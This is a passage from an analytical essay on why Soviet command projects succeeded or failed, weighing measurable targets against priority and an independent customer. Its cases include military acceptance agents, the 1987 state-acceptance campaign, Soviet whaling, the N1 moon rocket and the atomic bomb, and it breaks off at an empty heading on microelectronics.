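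Scott's most useful evidence comes from Soviet farming. Collective farms were fairly good at producing wheat, rye and other major grains, but bad at producing fruit, vegetables, eggs and dairy products, many of which came from the tiny private plots that farm workers kept. Scott was comparing the farms' grain with their fruit, so his claim is compatible with the 1965 grain harvest falling so far short of the plan. He explained the difference by comparing wheat with raspberries. A farm can sow wheat over a huge area, leave it largely alone, harvest it by machine and store it for years. Raspberries need the right soil, yearly pruning and several rounds of picking by hand, and they spoil within days.

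A clerk can weigh a tonne of raspberries as easily as a tonne of wheat, so if only the ease of counting mattered, collective farms should have been about as good at growing both. Weight indicates less about the quality of raspberries than of wheat, so measurability may explain part of the difference. But much of it comes from the work itself, in particular how often a worker has to look at the plant and decide what to do.

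### Whether Hayek had said it before

DeLong admired the book but was struck that economists had heard its main argument decades earlier. Ludwig von Mises made a version of it in 1920, and Friedrich Hayek developed it in the 1930s and 1940s in a dispute with socialist economists, who thought planners could imitate a market and improve on it.

Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy needs "never exists in concentrated or integrated form". A plant manager knows which machine is idle this week, and a shipper knows which boat is leaving half empty. They can't pass all this on to a planning board, and much of it would be out of date on arrival. Prices make that unnecessary. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise, although most of them don't know why.

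Scott mentions Hayek a few times but, according to DeLong, never cites the essays most relevant to his argument. Early in the book, Scott says he is not arguing for unfettered markets, because markets standardise things too. DeLong found this "at best undemonstrated". Scott complains about tasteless tomatoes bred for machine picking, but DeLong points out that people buy them because they're cheap. DeLong also sees metis throughout modern capitalism, from airline pilots to the flick of the wrist that gets a supermarket scanner to read a barcode. Farrell (2007), in *DeLong, Scott and Hayek*, replied that Scott's reasons for disagreeing with Hayek are in the book, though underplayed, and are at least partly compelling.

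The example of the German forest partly supports Scott here. A private landowner selling timber had much the same reason as the treasury to plant spruce in rows. He would have had a reason to stop only if buyers of the land could tell that the soil was getting worse, and for a long time nobody could.

Hayek's argument may explain more of why the Soviet command economy could build a rocket and still fail to stock the shops than Scott's does. Part of the problem Hayek describes is how to weigh millions of competing uses for the same tin. Leaders who put one project ahead of everything else settle that question for the project by decree, and can give it all the tin it needs. The engineers' practical knowledge still matters, but the planners no longer need to know what the tin is worth to everybody else.

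### Choosing the failures

Scott's book is subtitled *How Certain Schemes to Improve the Human Condition Have Failed*, and he chose failures as his main cases. DeLong asks why he began with German forestry rather than England, where systematic experiments had taught farmers a great deal about crop rotation and soil. DeLong answers that Scott thought the forest was typical of how twentieth-century states behaved. But a book about failures can't establish what was typical. Many states have mapped land and registered names without ruining anyone, and a estimate of how often legibility leads to harm would have to include them.

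*a review of seeing like a state in six tweets*, a Progress Forum post, objects to Scott's list of four conditions. The reviewer compares it to saying that the worst wildfires need undergrowth, a dry season, wind and a committed arsonist. The arsonist stands for the authoritarian state, which the reviewer thinks should have been the book's main target. *high modernism and expert knowledge* (2010), a blog post about the book, argues that it more or less was, and that Scott opposed authoritarian power, not science or modernity.

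Both readings fit Tanzania better than they fit the forest, where the second crop of spruce would have grown badly even under an elected government. Simplification can apparently do damage without a dictator, though losing a quarter of the timber over several generations is much less serious than a famine. And some of Scott's best evidence isn't open to the objection that he chose only failures, because it compares a success with a failure under the same regime, as with the wheat and the raspberries.

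### Counting people's ages

States also need legibility to provide things nearly everyone wants. A health service can't vaccinate children it doesn't know about. Political scientists Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang measured how well states know their populations by using the mistakes people make about their own ages.

Where few people have birth certificates or any official reason to know their exact age, many guess when a census-taker asks. They tend to choose round numbers, so the census shows far too many people aged 40 or 45 and too few aged 41 or 44. Demographers measure this with the Myers index. They count how many reported ages end in each digit from 0 to 9, and repeat the count over ten overlapping age ranges, because any single range has slightly more people at the younger end. If everyone reports correctly, each digit should get about 10 per cent. The index is half the sum of the absolute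 deviations from 10 per cent.

Suppose that 21 per cent of ages end in 0, 21 per cent end in 5, and 7.25 per cent end in each of the other eight digits. Compared with an even 10 per cent for each digit, 0 and 5 are together 22 points too high, and the other eight are together 22 points too low. The index is half the total of 44, or 22, which means that at least 22 per cent of people have given the wrong age. In Lee and Zhang, Sierra Leone's census of 2004 scores about 22, France's of 2006 about 0.3 and Switzerland's of 2000 about 0.15. Errors that cancel out may not affect the index, and a high score may reflect a lazy census-taker who invented the ages.

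Lee and Zhang published a larger study in 2017. The study used 370 censuses from 1960 to 2012, according to Knowt's *Lee, Zhang*, a set of study notes on the article. Among provinces in 12 countries, those with more accurate ages collected more income tax, after allowing for income per head, population density, rough terrain and distance from the capital. Countries with more accurate ages also had lower infant mortality, higher literacy and more children in primary school. According to the notes, Lee and Zhang called these results suggestive and not causal. The link with literacy is especially hard to interpret, because people who have been to school are better at working out their age.

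Later studies suggest that states need more than information about people to collect tax. Okunogbe (2025), in *Becoming Legible to the State*, found that collecting tax required both identifying taxpayers and enforcing payment. *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026) examines the cadastral land survey that France began under Napoleon. The survey didn't raise revenue overall and lowered it in the short run, though it later brought local gains where the central government had run it.

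Information can also be useful to a state without being standardised. Li, Liu and Ma (2026) studied gazetteers, the local encyclopaedias of imperial China, in 267 prefectures between 960 and 1911. Gazetteers helped the state extend its power into a prefecture because they recorded in rich, concrete detail what was peculiar to the place. If this is right, Scott drew too sharp a line between what a state can read and what local people know, since officials could write some of that knowledge down and use it.

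Better records may also change how rulers govern. *Fiscal legibility and state development* (2024), a study of colonial Mexico, argues that rulers tend to leave a region to local elites when they can't see what it produces, and to replace those elites with direct agents of the state once they can monitor it. Rulers may therefore attempt command mostly where they can already monitor results. If so, many successful command projects would have measurable targets even if the targets didn't help them succeed.

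### What Scott would expect of a rocket programme

Scott's argument and the measurability claim both suggest that a command economy can put a rocket into orbit, so a successful launch doesn't help us choose between them. They differ over what happens inside the programme and afterwards.

If command works because of a clear test, officials who have one can press hard for results, and only qualities of the rocket that the test doesn't cover, such as ease of repair, should suffer. Scott, by contrast, would expect the programme to depend on engineers and fitters who quietly depart from the written plan. If he is right, strictly enforcing the plan should make things worse, however clear the final test is. One could check this by comparing workshops that had the same target but different freedom to improvise.

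Scott would also expect some of the damage to appear late, and outside the programme's own figures. A programme that takes the best welders from other factories, or drives out awkward people who know why things break, may meet its first target more easily. If it needs them again, later rounds should go worse even if the target is just as clear. The measurability claim gives no reason to expect such a decline. A decline would not prove Scott right, since later targets are often harder and leaders lose interest, but a programme that kept improving for decades under rigid central control would count against him.

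A government that needs one bomb by a certain date may finish before the damage from its methods affects the project, like a forester who needs only the first crop of trees. A steel industry is more like Scott's forest because it has to deliver every year. In both cases the damage may be hard to find, because a project with first claim on resources can replace what it has used up by taking more from others, and the shortage then appears in their accounts.

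## The view that priority and a customer able to refuse mattered more

The main rival explanation is that Soviet arms factories did well mostly because the leadership gave them first claim on the best resources and let the army reject bad work. On this view, a clear test of success also helped, but less.

### Four sources of effectiveness

*Perestroika and Change in Soviet Weapons Acquisition* (Alexander 1990), a report by the American research organisation RAND for the US Department of Defense, is a leading statement of this view. Alexander attributes the arms industry's effectiveness to ample resources, priority in actual delivery, a buyer with the right to refuse, and an approach to design that suited the Soviet economy.

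The resources were very large. Several estimates put the military share of everything the machine-building industry made at about 40 per cent.

A generous allocation in the plan didn't guarantee that anything would arrive. Planners set targets that the economy couldn't meet in full, to keep managers under pressure. The plan therefore promised customers more materials than suppliers would produce, and some customers had to go without. Arms factories were seldom among them. Suppliers had to complete military orders first. Local party secretaries took materials from civilian plants for military ones and found transport to move them. The Military-Industrial Commission, a government body in Moscow, policed military orders across all the ministries. If aluminium sheet was short, an aircraft plant was far more likely to get it than a toaster factory. Farming, by contrast, often had priority only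 in speeches. Yegor Ligachev, a member of the Politburo, complained that planners paid lip service to the food programme while cutting its resources.

The Soviet military was also an unusual customer. The General Staff had to match foreign armies, so it had good reason to know what it wanted, and the leadership let the Ministry of Defence reject products that fell short.

Designers changed weapons gradually, kept them simple and relied on parts that familiar suppliers could already make. The T-62 tank appeared at about the same time as the American M60A1. It weighed 42 tons against the American tank's 54, and had a manual transmission, a 40-year-old engine and no rangefinder. When a project was too new or complicated for this approach, as the atomic bomb and long-range missiles were, the leaders created a special body for it that reported directly to them.

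Alexander thought that without the first three advantages, which were all political favours, the arms industry would have performed at close to the level of civilian industry. A rough test came in March 1988, when the government dissolved the ministry that made machinery for light industry and food processing and handed 220 of its plants to the defence ministries. It also told arms producers to make more consumer goods. Managers who had delivered tanks and aircraft now had civilian orders without military priority, and they soon ran into the unreliable supplies and weak links with users that managers in civilian industry had always faced. This fits Alexander's view, although he was writing less than two years into the change, and the managers were also making unfamiliar products.

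He distinguishes effectiveness from efficiency. The industry supplied weapons that the Soviet armed forces could rely on, but nobody watched the cost closely. American intelligence analysts estimated that the resources needed to produce Soviet weapons had doubled in a decade, while the cost of producing the same weapons in the United States would have risen by about 15 per cent.

Priority also can't be extended to everyone, since it means being served before somebody else. Even within the arms industry, officials issued so many priority orders that some factories couldn't fill them all and chose the easiest ones. If Alexander is right, the priority given to guns was one reason the boots were bad, so comparing the two exaggerates what command could have achieved across the whole economy.

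### A contract for a hundred guns

Every Soviet customer had some formal power over a bad supplier. A customer could claim a refund or go to arbitration, and from 1929 a manager could face criminal charges over poor quality. But claims took a long time, and the customer would probably need the same supplier again the following year.

Even the army had this problem, which economists call a hold-up. One side commits to a deal, and the other takes advantage of how expensive it would be for the first to leave. Harrison and Markevich explain it with an invented contract for guns.

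The army has 100,000 roubles to spend. A good gun costs the factory 1,000 roubles to make and is worth 1,000 to the army. A poor gun looks the same and costs 500 roubles to make, but is worth only 250 to the army. Since poor guns cost more than they are worth, the army and the factory agree on 100 good ones.

Once the army has signed, the factory starts replacing good guns with poor ones. Each replacement saves the factory 500 roubles and costs the army 750. The factory still delivers 100 guns, so an outsider can't easily prove that it has failed to fulfil the plan. The army knows it is being cheated, but finding another supplier would cost it 45,000 roubles. It will put up with losses of up to that amount, so the factory can make 45,000 ÷ 750 = 60 replacements. The army ends up with 40 good guns worth 40,000 roubles and 60 poor ones worth 15,000.

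The army has lost 45,000 roubles but the factory has saved only 30,000. The other 15,000 is wasted, because the factory has spent 30,000 roubles making poor guns that are worth 15,000 to the army. Both sides could do better if the factory made fewer guns and made them all well.

| Delivery for 100,000 roubles | Good guns | Poor guns | Cost to the factory | Worth to the army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
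| The contract | 100 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| After the hold-up | 40 | 60 | 70,000 | 55,000 |
| Bargain that gives the factory all the gain | 55 | 0 | 55,000 | 55,000 |
| Bargain that gives the army all the gain | 70 | 0 | 70,000 | 70,000 |

If the factory delivers anywhere between 55 and 70 good guns, neither side is worse off than it was under the hold-up. But a delivery of 60 guns, for example, is obviously 40 short. The factory will agree only if it trusts the army not to report the shortfall, so the two have to hide it together.

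In a market economy, the buyer and seller might have avoided the problem by merging or by signing a long-term contract. In 1927, Stalin rejected proposals to give the army powers over the arms industry, probably because he preferred to keep soldiers and industrialists divided. Long-term contracts were worthless because officials rewrote them every year.

The guns are only an illustration, but they suggest that the army's representatives should have been strict about quality and relaxed about quantity and deadlines. Harrison and Markevich found in the archives that they were. The party's audit commission uncovered many arms factories that had reported unfinished goods as complete, and a military representative had raised the alarm in only two of these cases. In 1944 one representative and a factory director signed a cable reporting 101.5 per cent of the April plan, though both knew that the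 figure included part of May's output.

This casts doubt on the idea that command worked in the arms industry because Moscow could count the guns. The army let the number of guns fall short and helped to falsify the count to protect their quality, which was harder for Moscow to check.

### Officers in the factories

The army could strike such bargains because it had its own people inside the factories. A 1930 reform created military agents, officers who checked weapons before the army accepted them. They could enter any part of the factory at any hour and read any document about production. If they found substandard work, they could refuse the goods and, if necessary, stop production. The director couldn't give them orders, though he could complain to their superiors. Only the defence ministry paid them, and the rules forbade them to accept anything from the factory.

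The number of agents and support staff rose from between 2,000 and 3,000 in 1938 to 20,281 by 1940, according to *Quality, experience, and monopoly* (Markevich and Harrison, 2006), a companion study by the same two historians. By then the army was also paying its agents better than the factories paid their own inspectors. At one factory in 1947, the factory inspectors averaged 400 roubles a month including bonuses, while the agents' civilian assistants earned 600 and the officers up to 2,000. The factory inspectors resented this. One said that the military team at his plant needed 40 minutes to decide and could spend the rest of the day catching flies and singing songs. The army considered it normal for acceptance work to fill no more than half of an agent's time.

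The factory inspectors had the same blueprints and looked at the same goods, but they worked for the director. Before the war, one chief inspector refused to pass defective weapons without a written order. The director gave way, then sacked him two months later. Another tried to cable the ministry about the pressure on him, but his director stopped the cable.

In the first nine months of 1940, munitions factory no. 184 produced 6.6 million shell cases. The factory's own inspectors scrapped 2.74 per cent of them, and the military agent then scrapped a further 10.5 per cent, or nearly 700,000. Both were inspecting the same product, so the ease of measuring a shell case can't explain the difference, which probably came from the agent's independence.

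Some agents may have rejected good work to protect themselves, as managers often alleged. In 1946 the director of factory no. 188 complained that agents were forcing him to destroy serviceable goods. Representatives of three government bodies investigated and concluded that all the goods were substandard.

Rejections could nearly halt a high-priority factory. In January and February 1934 the Tula gun factory made 3,000 carbines and presented them for inspection 23,000 times, an average of almost eight times each. The army accepted only 800 rifles from the factory in those two months, and none of its 106 machine guns. At two armament factories in 1946–47, the agents rejected more than 40 per cent of output.

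The two sides did not settle on a standard after a few years, which would have made rejections rare. Markevich and Harrison explain why with a small model. In each period, the army hopes for the quality it got last time plus an increase, γ. It rejects a share of output equal to β times the gap between the quality it hoped for and the quality it gets. The factory raises quality above the minimum it would choose for itself by α times the previous period's rejection rate. Once quality and the rejection rate stop changing, the army rejects a share βγ of the output, and quality is αβγ above the minimum.

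Suppose a perfect gun scores 1 and the factory's minimum is 0.6, with γ = 0.2, β = 0.5 and α = 0.8. The army will keep rejecting 10 per cent of the guns, and quality will settle at 0.68, although the army hopes for 0.88 every time. If the army doubles γ, rejections rise to 20 per cent and quality to 0.76. The numbers are arbitrary, but permanent rejections needn't mean the system is failing, because the factory would go back to 0.6 if the army never rejected anything.

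Bribery could have ruined the arrangement. Markevich and Harrison found only one documented case, in 1936, when a factory director offered an agent cash to accept substandard munitions bound for Spain. They suggest that good pay and an easy job may have made agents hard to bribe. But some relevant files were still secret, and the defence ministry banned payments to agents three times in the 1930s, which suggests that such payments were being made.

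### Tanks in wartime, and the army's boots

An agent couldn't refuse everything, because the army needed weapons. Standards dropped when war came. In July 1943 agents accepted 99 per cent of the tanks that factories supplied, often after several tests and with known defects. A senior officer recalled that only about a quarter of the Soviet tanks took part in one engagement on the Stalingrad front. Technical faults accounted for 12 per cent of all Soviet tank losses during the war.

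Quality still recovered at tank factory no. 183, which was formed early in the war from plants evacuated from five places. In 1942 only 7 per cent of the tanks it delivered were free of defects, and the average tank had 3.6 defects. By 1945, 49 per cent were free of defects and the average had fallen to 0.8. Tanks had high priority throughout, so priority alone doesn't explain the improvement, and the agents hardly ever refused a tank permanently. Markevich and Harrison attribute the improvement to growing output and experience. The agents' record of defects may also have helped the factory learn from its mistakes, but we can't tell from the figures whether it did.

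The army valued its agents enough to keep them at the factories even then. It rejected at least three wartime proposals to use fewer officers by merging its purchasing departments, arguing that quality would suffer.

The right to refuse improved the army's footwear much less. A party audit in 1937 found that soldiers' boots were made of completely unsatisfactory leather, and that at some factories up to half of the footwear the agents had accepted was substandard. Each agent covered four to six factories, sometimes more, and couldn't check any of them systematically. Three years later, auditors found that agents in the light and textile industries were still accepting bad goods on a massive scale.

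The boots were bought by the same army that rejected carbines eight times over. Its agents' rights were less clear in the footwear factories, because the ministry for light industry had spent two years considering draft rules on them. Boots are also harder to judge than shell cases. Either might explain part of the difference. But auditors easily recognised bad leather when they looked, so an agent with enough time presumably could have too. The army seems to have put its effort into weapons and tolerated bad boots, which supports the view that priority mattered.

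### State acceptance in 1987

Half a century later, Mikhail Gorbachev tried to introduce an equivalent of the military agents in civilian industry. In January 1987 his government placed independent inspectors in some 1,500 enterprises under a programme called *gospriyemka*, or state acceptance. These were only 3 per cent of industrial enterprises, but they included many of the largest. They produced a fifth of industrial output and 60 per cent of civilian machinery, according to the CIA's *The Soviet Quality Control Campaign* (1987). The inspectors answered to the State Committee for Standards, not the factory. They could refuse bad goods, but the factories did not get the priority for supplies that the army had.

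On average, inspectors sent back between 10 and 20 per cent of an enterprise's January and February output for repair, and industrial production fell below its level of a year earlier. Severe weather and transport problems caused some of the fall. Production grew by 0.6 per cent over the first quarter as a whole and by 2.4 per cent in the second. Products that the inspectors covered heavily did worse. The plan for 1987 called for 4.1 per cent more television sets and 2 per cent more tractors by horsepower, but in the first half of the year output of televisions fell by 10 per cent and of tractors by 5.5 per cent.

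Workers lost bonuses when inspectors rejected their products, and Gorbachev acknowledged that pay at some plants had dropped by 20 to 30 per cent. The Soviet press reported at least five work stoppages. At an instruments plant in Kazakhstan, employees refused to work after none of their truck scales passed inspection.

Some factories did improve. Managers dug out technical standards that nobody had looked at for ten years. A Moscow plant added a more advanced stage to its drill finishing. At a factory in Kamenets-Podolsk, in Ukraine, the share of pocket tape recorders that passed at the first attempt doubled, according to a July 1988 newspaper article translated in JPRS's *Soviet Union Economic Affairs* (1988), a US government digest of the Soviet press.

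Rejections across the programme fell by 20 per cent between the first and second quarters of 1987. The goods may have been getting better, but the CIA found many signs that the inspectors were giving up. One enterprise delayed its quality checks until dark, when defects were harder to see. Others called workers back after the inspectors had gone home and delivered what they made straight to customers. A director at a machine-building plant attached used acceptance stamps to rejected goods. Another plant sent the same faulty industrial scales back to an inspector four times in one day, until he passed them. Officials also granted formal exemptions. The television factory at Vitebsk persuaded its inspectors to limit the number and types of defects they would report.

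*Pravda* printed a complaint from a Moscow woman who had saved for three years to buy a colour television. State inspectors had stamped the set's certificate, but its legs were different lengths and the screen went blank after an hour and a half.

The most basic problem was supplies. A factory making tractors under state acceptance still bought parts from factories outside the programme, and rejecting the tractor did nothing to improve them. A Soviet economist, V. Faltsman, wrote in 1988 that the programme had created gaps in quality between linked producers and slowed growth at weak factories and those they dealt with. A few plants tried to solve the problem by inspecting incoming materials, as military agents did. The government planned to bring in another 727 enterprises in January 1988, nearly half of them suppliers to plants already in the programme.

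But by July 1988 the conversion of enterprises to state acceptance had slowed noticeably, according to V. Gogunskiy, an economist in western Ukraine whose article JPRS translated. He complained that the service had taken about 200 of the best specialists in his region away from engineering work. In 1990 Alexander counted state acceptance among several "hapless" attempts to copy the defence sector, none of which had captured what made that sector work.

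Alexander's view would predict this failure, since the government had copied the inspectors without the priority in supply. But it had left out the customer as well. Unlike the military agents, whose army would have to fight with the guns they inspected, the state inspectors worked for a standards office that would not use the products. Many of them had also worked at the same plant until recently. We therefore can't tell from the campaign whether priority or a committed customer mattered more. Soviet leaders also expected civilian factories to adjust in two or three months, though the army had spent ten years building up its corps of agents.

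### Whether the agents worked by making quality verifiable

Supporters of the measurability view can reply, with good reason, that a customer able to refuse is one way of creating a measurable target. Harrison and Markevich themselves say that the military agents made quality more verifiable. An officer with the blueprints and a test range could turn a vague complaint about bad guns into a documented list of defects. By refusing the guns, he also turned a quality problem into a shortfall in quantity, which anyone in Moscow could see. On this reading, the success of Soviet weapons supports the measurability view.

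The state acceptance campaign is weaker evidence against that view than it looks. At the start, many inspectors and workers lacked even simple measuring instruments, and some factories had to build their own. If inspectors couldn't measure the goods properly, the campaign hadn't really made quality verifiable.

The evidence is thin, but this reply seems only half right. It explains how the agents got results, but not why the shell-case plant's own inspectors passed so many cases that the agent then scrapped. Proving that goods were bad took people whom the director couldn't sack, and the state paid for enough of them to check weapons properly but not boots. How measurable a product was therefore depended partly on how much priority the leadership gave it.

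Checking a product against its specification also doesn't show that anyone wants it. Gogunskiy reported that some state inspectors were checking the quality of goods designed in the 1960s. Even a perfect inspection would have confirmed only that these goods matched their obsolete designs. The army set the requirements for its own weapons, so a gun that met them was more likely to suit its user.

Later weapons provide better evidence that measurability mattered in its own right. From the 1970s, aircraft and ships depended increasingly on sensors, computers and communications equipment, which were much harder to test before use. The armed forces still had their agents and their right to refuse, but Alexander thought that both had become much less effective. In 1990 the head of the military agents responsible for equipment on a nuclear-powered missile cruiser admitted that the agents were more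 of a coarse filter than a fine one, because many faults showed up only on board. Factories kept shipping defective equipment even when the ship's officers refused to sign for it, and the navy bought it because there was no other supplier.

The head of the Mikoyan design bureau said that the MiG-29 fighter ran 40 to 50 per cent longer between failures than the American F-16. But Alexander put the previous generation's lead over its American counterparts at 80 to 90 per cent, so even if the MiG-29 figure is right, the Soviet advantage was shrinking. Monopoly suppliers and weak civilian technology, especially in microelectronics, were part of the cause. The problems were apparently surfacing in the 1970s, and Gorbachev's government began to cut the military's priority only in the late 1980s, so the loss of priority can't have started them.

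## Soviet projects that do not fit the pattern

The Soviet Union never landed a cosmonaut on the Moon, and its whaling fleets ran short of whales, even though both projects had measurable targets. The first Soviet atomic bomb succeeded without a steady stream of countable results, which suggests that command does not always need one. Soviet microelectronics lagged behind even though it had the leadership's attention and anyone with the right instruments could test its products.

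### Whaling by the ton

A Soviet whaling fleet had a factory ship, which processed the carcasses, and sometimes more than 20 smaller vessels, which did the hunting. Planners gave each fleet a target for its catch and another for gross output, measured in tons of raw product. Crews that met their targets earned a bonus of 25 to 60 per cent of their salary, according to Ivashchenko and Clapham in *Too Much Is Never Enough*. Planners often set the next year's target at the level the fleet had just reached. The government also gave whaling considerable priority. The jobs paid unusually well, and between 1959 and 1963 the government added five new fleets to its existing two.

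The targets worked very well as incentives. In the North Pacific, the Soviet catch of sperm whales rose from 3,269 in 1961 to 15,205 in 1966. The Soviet Union had signed the international whaling convention of 1946, which restricted catches and protected some species, but its fleets secretly broke the rules for about thirty years. Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate that the fleets killed 534,119 whales in all and did not report 178,726 of them to the International Whaling Commission.

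Two Soviet fleets killed about 25,000 humpback whales in the Antarctic in two seasons, from 1959 to 1961. Whaling stations on the coasts of Australia and New Zealand then closed for lack of whales. In 1962 scientists working with the Soviet fleets reported that three stocks of humpbacks had been almost completely wiped out. They added that it would not be quite right to blame the whalers, who could not have met the plan without killing undersized animals, most of them calves.

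In 1966 the whaling fleet *Dalniy Vostok* missed its plan even though it killed 6,006 whales, 4,391 of them illegally. Two years later the government inspectors on board tried to stop it from hunting undersized sperm whales. The fleet received two coded telegrams at the same time. In one, the first deputy minister of fisheries called the illegal hunting unacceptable. The other suggested that the fleet produce 12,000 tons more than its plan required. The captains grew careful and caught nothing for three days. In the end the ministry told the inspectors to work with the fleet's managers to meet the plan.

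Soviet whalers worked so fast that they wasted much of the fat and meat, according to the online magazine Inverse, which doubts that the industry was ever profitable. Ivashchenko and Clapham write that internal reports suggest the large fleets made a profit until the end of the 1960s, but the state set the prices, so it's hard to say what the profit meant. Pacific Standard's *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century* describes environmental crimes as usually the most rational of crimes, because someone gets rich, but finds no such logic in Soviet whaling.

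The false reports also misled the Commission. Soviet fleets in the North Pacific were killing large numbers of undersized female sperm whales and reporting them as males, so the Commission concluded that whalers were taking too many males. It lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage whalers to hunt the smaller females, which the Soviet fleets had already depleted.

Command was only part of the problem, since the Commission set its legal limits too high for every country, and Japan also falsified its sperm whale figures, though on a smaller scale. Still, whaling is strong evidence that a measurable target isn't enough to produce something worth having. In Scott's German forest, the damage took generations to appear, but scientists and inspectors told Soviet officials about the damage to the whales within a few seasons. Even so, officials got no credit under the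 plan for leaving whales alive.

### The N1 moon rocket

The N1 was a giant rocket that was supposed to put a cosmonaut on the Moon before the Americans. Khrushchev approved the landing on 3 August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech. *Fighting Each Other* (Siddiqi, 2014) gives the project's cost as 4.5 billion roubles. The N1 flew four times between February 1969 and November 1972 and failed each time before the first stage finished burning. The last flight lasted about 107 seconds, according to the space history website RussianSpaceWeb. The government suspended the project in 1974.

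The N1 project had a very clear goal, but its official priority brought it little support in practice. The armed forces controlled much of the money for space and wanted missiles. In January 1965 the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, told air force officials that the country could not afford flights to the Moon. His successor, Andrei Grechko, refused to provide people or money. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer, tried to interest the generals by proposing a belt of hundreds of military satellites, but they never asked for the rocket. The N1 therefore lacked reliable priority and a committed customer, two of the advantages that Alexander thought most important.

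The Soviet moon program also lacked the country's leading designer of rocket engines, Valentin Glushko. Korolev wanted to burn kerosene with liquid oxygen, which could lift more, but the oxygen had to stay extremely cold. Glushko preferred toxic propellants that could stay in a missile for long periods, because the military needed missiles that were ready to launch. In July 1962 a commission of experts sided with Korolev, and Glushko refused to build the engines. Khrushchev invited both men and their wives to his country house but failed to reconcile them. Korolev gave the job to Nikolai Kuznetsov, an aircraft engine designer who had never built a rocket engine that flew. In 1967 the Politburo approved work on a rival moon rocket by Glushko and another designer, but it soon dropped the idea.

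Siddiqi argues that Soviet rocket design was less like a hierarchy than a market. Powerful designers competed for contracts from officials who lacked the expertise to choose between them and were afraid of offending the designers' patrons. If he is right, the N1 moon rocket is weaker evidence about command projects than its place in a planned economy would suggest.

Officials also had trouble finding out how the work was going. Boris Chertok, one of Korolev's deputies, describes a December 1966 meeting at the Central Committee in his memoirs, *Rockets and People* (published in English by NASA). Yuri Mozzhorin, who ran the space industry's main research institute, put up posters comparing the cost of a Moon landing with the money available, and said that the 1968 deadline was impossible. When someone suggested taking money from spy satellites and other space projects, he replied that together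 they cost only a fifth of the N1's shortfall.

Dmitriy Ustinov, the party secretary for the defence industry, was furious. Korolev had died that January, and the engineer standing in for his successor promised to meet the deadlines if he got help. The designer of the launch site privately agreed with Mozzhorin but said nothing, because nobody asked him. The N1's designers had understated its costs from the start to avoid frightening the finance ministry. Chertok writes that everyone knew about this "but pretended that no one was being deceived". The N1 faced a final test that nobody could fake, but this did not make the earlier reports more honest.

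### One test at the end

Kuznetsov's engines were efficient but not very powerful, so the first stage needed 30 of them. Nobody fired all 30 together on the ground. RussianSpaceWeb's page on the first stage says the stage's size prevented such a test, while Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race* cites a shortage of time and money for a new test stand. Leonid Voskresensky, one of Korolev's senior deputies, resigned in 1964 after a shouting match over the decision not to run the test.

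Soviet engineers were used to perfecting missiles by launching them, finding out what had gone wrong and launching again. Mozzhorin thought this made no sense for a rocket as large and expensive as the N1, and that more testing on the ground would lower the total cost. The second launch, on 3 July 1969, suggests he was right. An engine exploded a quarter of a second before lift-off. The rocket rose about 200 metres, fell back and destroyed the launch pad, which would take at least a year to rebuild.

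Everybody could see that the launch had failed, and the investigators agreed on which engine had exploded, but they couldn't agree on why. Kuznetsov's team insisted that a piece of metal had got into the oxygen pump. Another engineer suspected that the pump's rotor had shifted and struck its casing. His explanation was unwelcome, because if the pumps could explode by themselves, the flights would have to stop. He told only the chief designer, who had approved the engines with Kuznetsov and didn't want to blame Kuznetsov.

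The N1's electrical generator did get thorough testing. It had to run for only 12 minutes in flight, but its makers built 39 turbine drives just for testing and ran them for almost 4,000 hours in total, despite ministry complaints about missed deadlines. The generator worked reliably in flight, but it caused electrical interference in the system meant to shut down faulty engines. Chertok thought that firing the complete first stage on the ground would have revealed many of the problems that appeared on the first flight.

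Kuznetsov's bureau kept improving the engines after the cancellation and stored 150 of them. In 2013 an American rocket, Antares, flew successfully with two of them. The design could therefore work, though another Antares exploded in 2014 after an oxygen pump in one of these engines failed.

### An airliner that had not passed its tests

The Tu-144, a supersonic airliner, achieved its most visible goal of flying before Concorde, its British and French rival. It first flew on 31 December 1968, two months ahead of Concorde, but it carried passengers only between November 1977 and June 1978.

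Lack of priority can't explain this result. Alexander reports that the project, though nominally civilian, had the full backing of the party and government, including Ustinov and the head of the Military-Industrial Commission. It also had a customer in the ministry of civil aviation and official state tests that every aircraft was supposed to pass before entering service.

In the summer of 1977, senior officials ordered passenger flights to start that autumn. A former deputy minister of civil aviation later said that the plan reached him after all the other managers had signed it. He refused to sign because the aircraft had not passed its state tests, and said that going ahead would be a fraud agreed by both sides, but the flights still took place.

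The army's agents could refuse a gun because the leadership wanted them to. When the leadership wanted an aircraft in service, the civil aviation ministry's right to refuse it had much less effect. The leadership could also check the date of the first passenger flight more easily than it could check safety, so officials could meet its target by ignoring safety, which mattered more. Alexander thought this pattern had spread to the armed forces by the late 1980s. For example, a retired naval captain complained that the state tests of the submarine *Komsomolets* had been shoddy.

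### The atomic bomb

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Stalin put Lavrentiy Beria, his longtime secret police chief, in charge of a crash programme. Temporary high-level commissions, rather than an ordinary ministry, managed atomic weapons until after Stalin's death, according to Harrison and Markevich in *Hierarchies and Markets*.

Beria could not judge a physicist's calculations, and no monthly total could have shown him whether the finished device would explode. Only the test explosion showed that it worked. Engineers and scientists did have some useful measures before the test. They could see whether a reactor sustained a chain reaction, as the first Soviet reactor did in December 1946, and they could weigh the plutonium that later reactors produced. But producing more plutonium would not have helped if the bomb didn't work.

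The bomb project had almost everything that the N1 lacked. Siddiqi describes its resources as almost limitless and says that no other organisation competed with it until the late 1950s. The leadership also shielded the project's top scientists from much of the ideological pressure that other Soviet scientists faced. Siddiqi warns against treating it as typical of large Soviet scientific projects.

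Espionage also helped the project greatly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, passed its design to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed that design. Soviet scientists still had to check the information and build a whole industry to produce the plutonium. But they knew the main idea worked, because a device of this kind had already exploded. In Nelson's terms, they had obtained know-how that the Americans had gained through their own experiments.

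Chertok writes that after the war the government ordered factories to copy the German V-2 missile and the American B-29 bomber, and that they did so quickly. The designers of the N1 moon rocket had no existing rocket to copy. They chose a type of engine that the Americans had avoided as too advanced. They knew how the Americans were testing their own moon rocket, but Chertok writes that the Soviet rocket industry could not afford the same methods.

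The Soviet bomb project is good evidence that a command project can succeed without a running measure of its progress. It is much weaker evidence that the decisive test caused the success, because the project also had unlimited money, scientists with unusual freedom and a design known to work.

### Why a campaign could not build microelectronics

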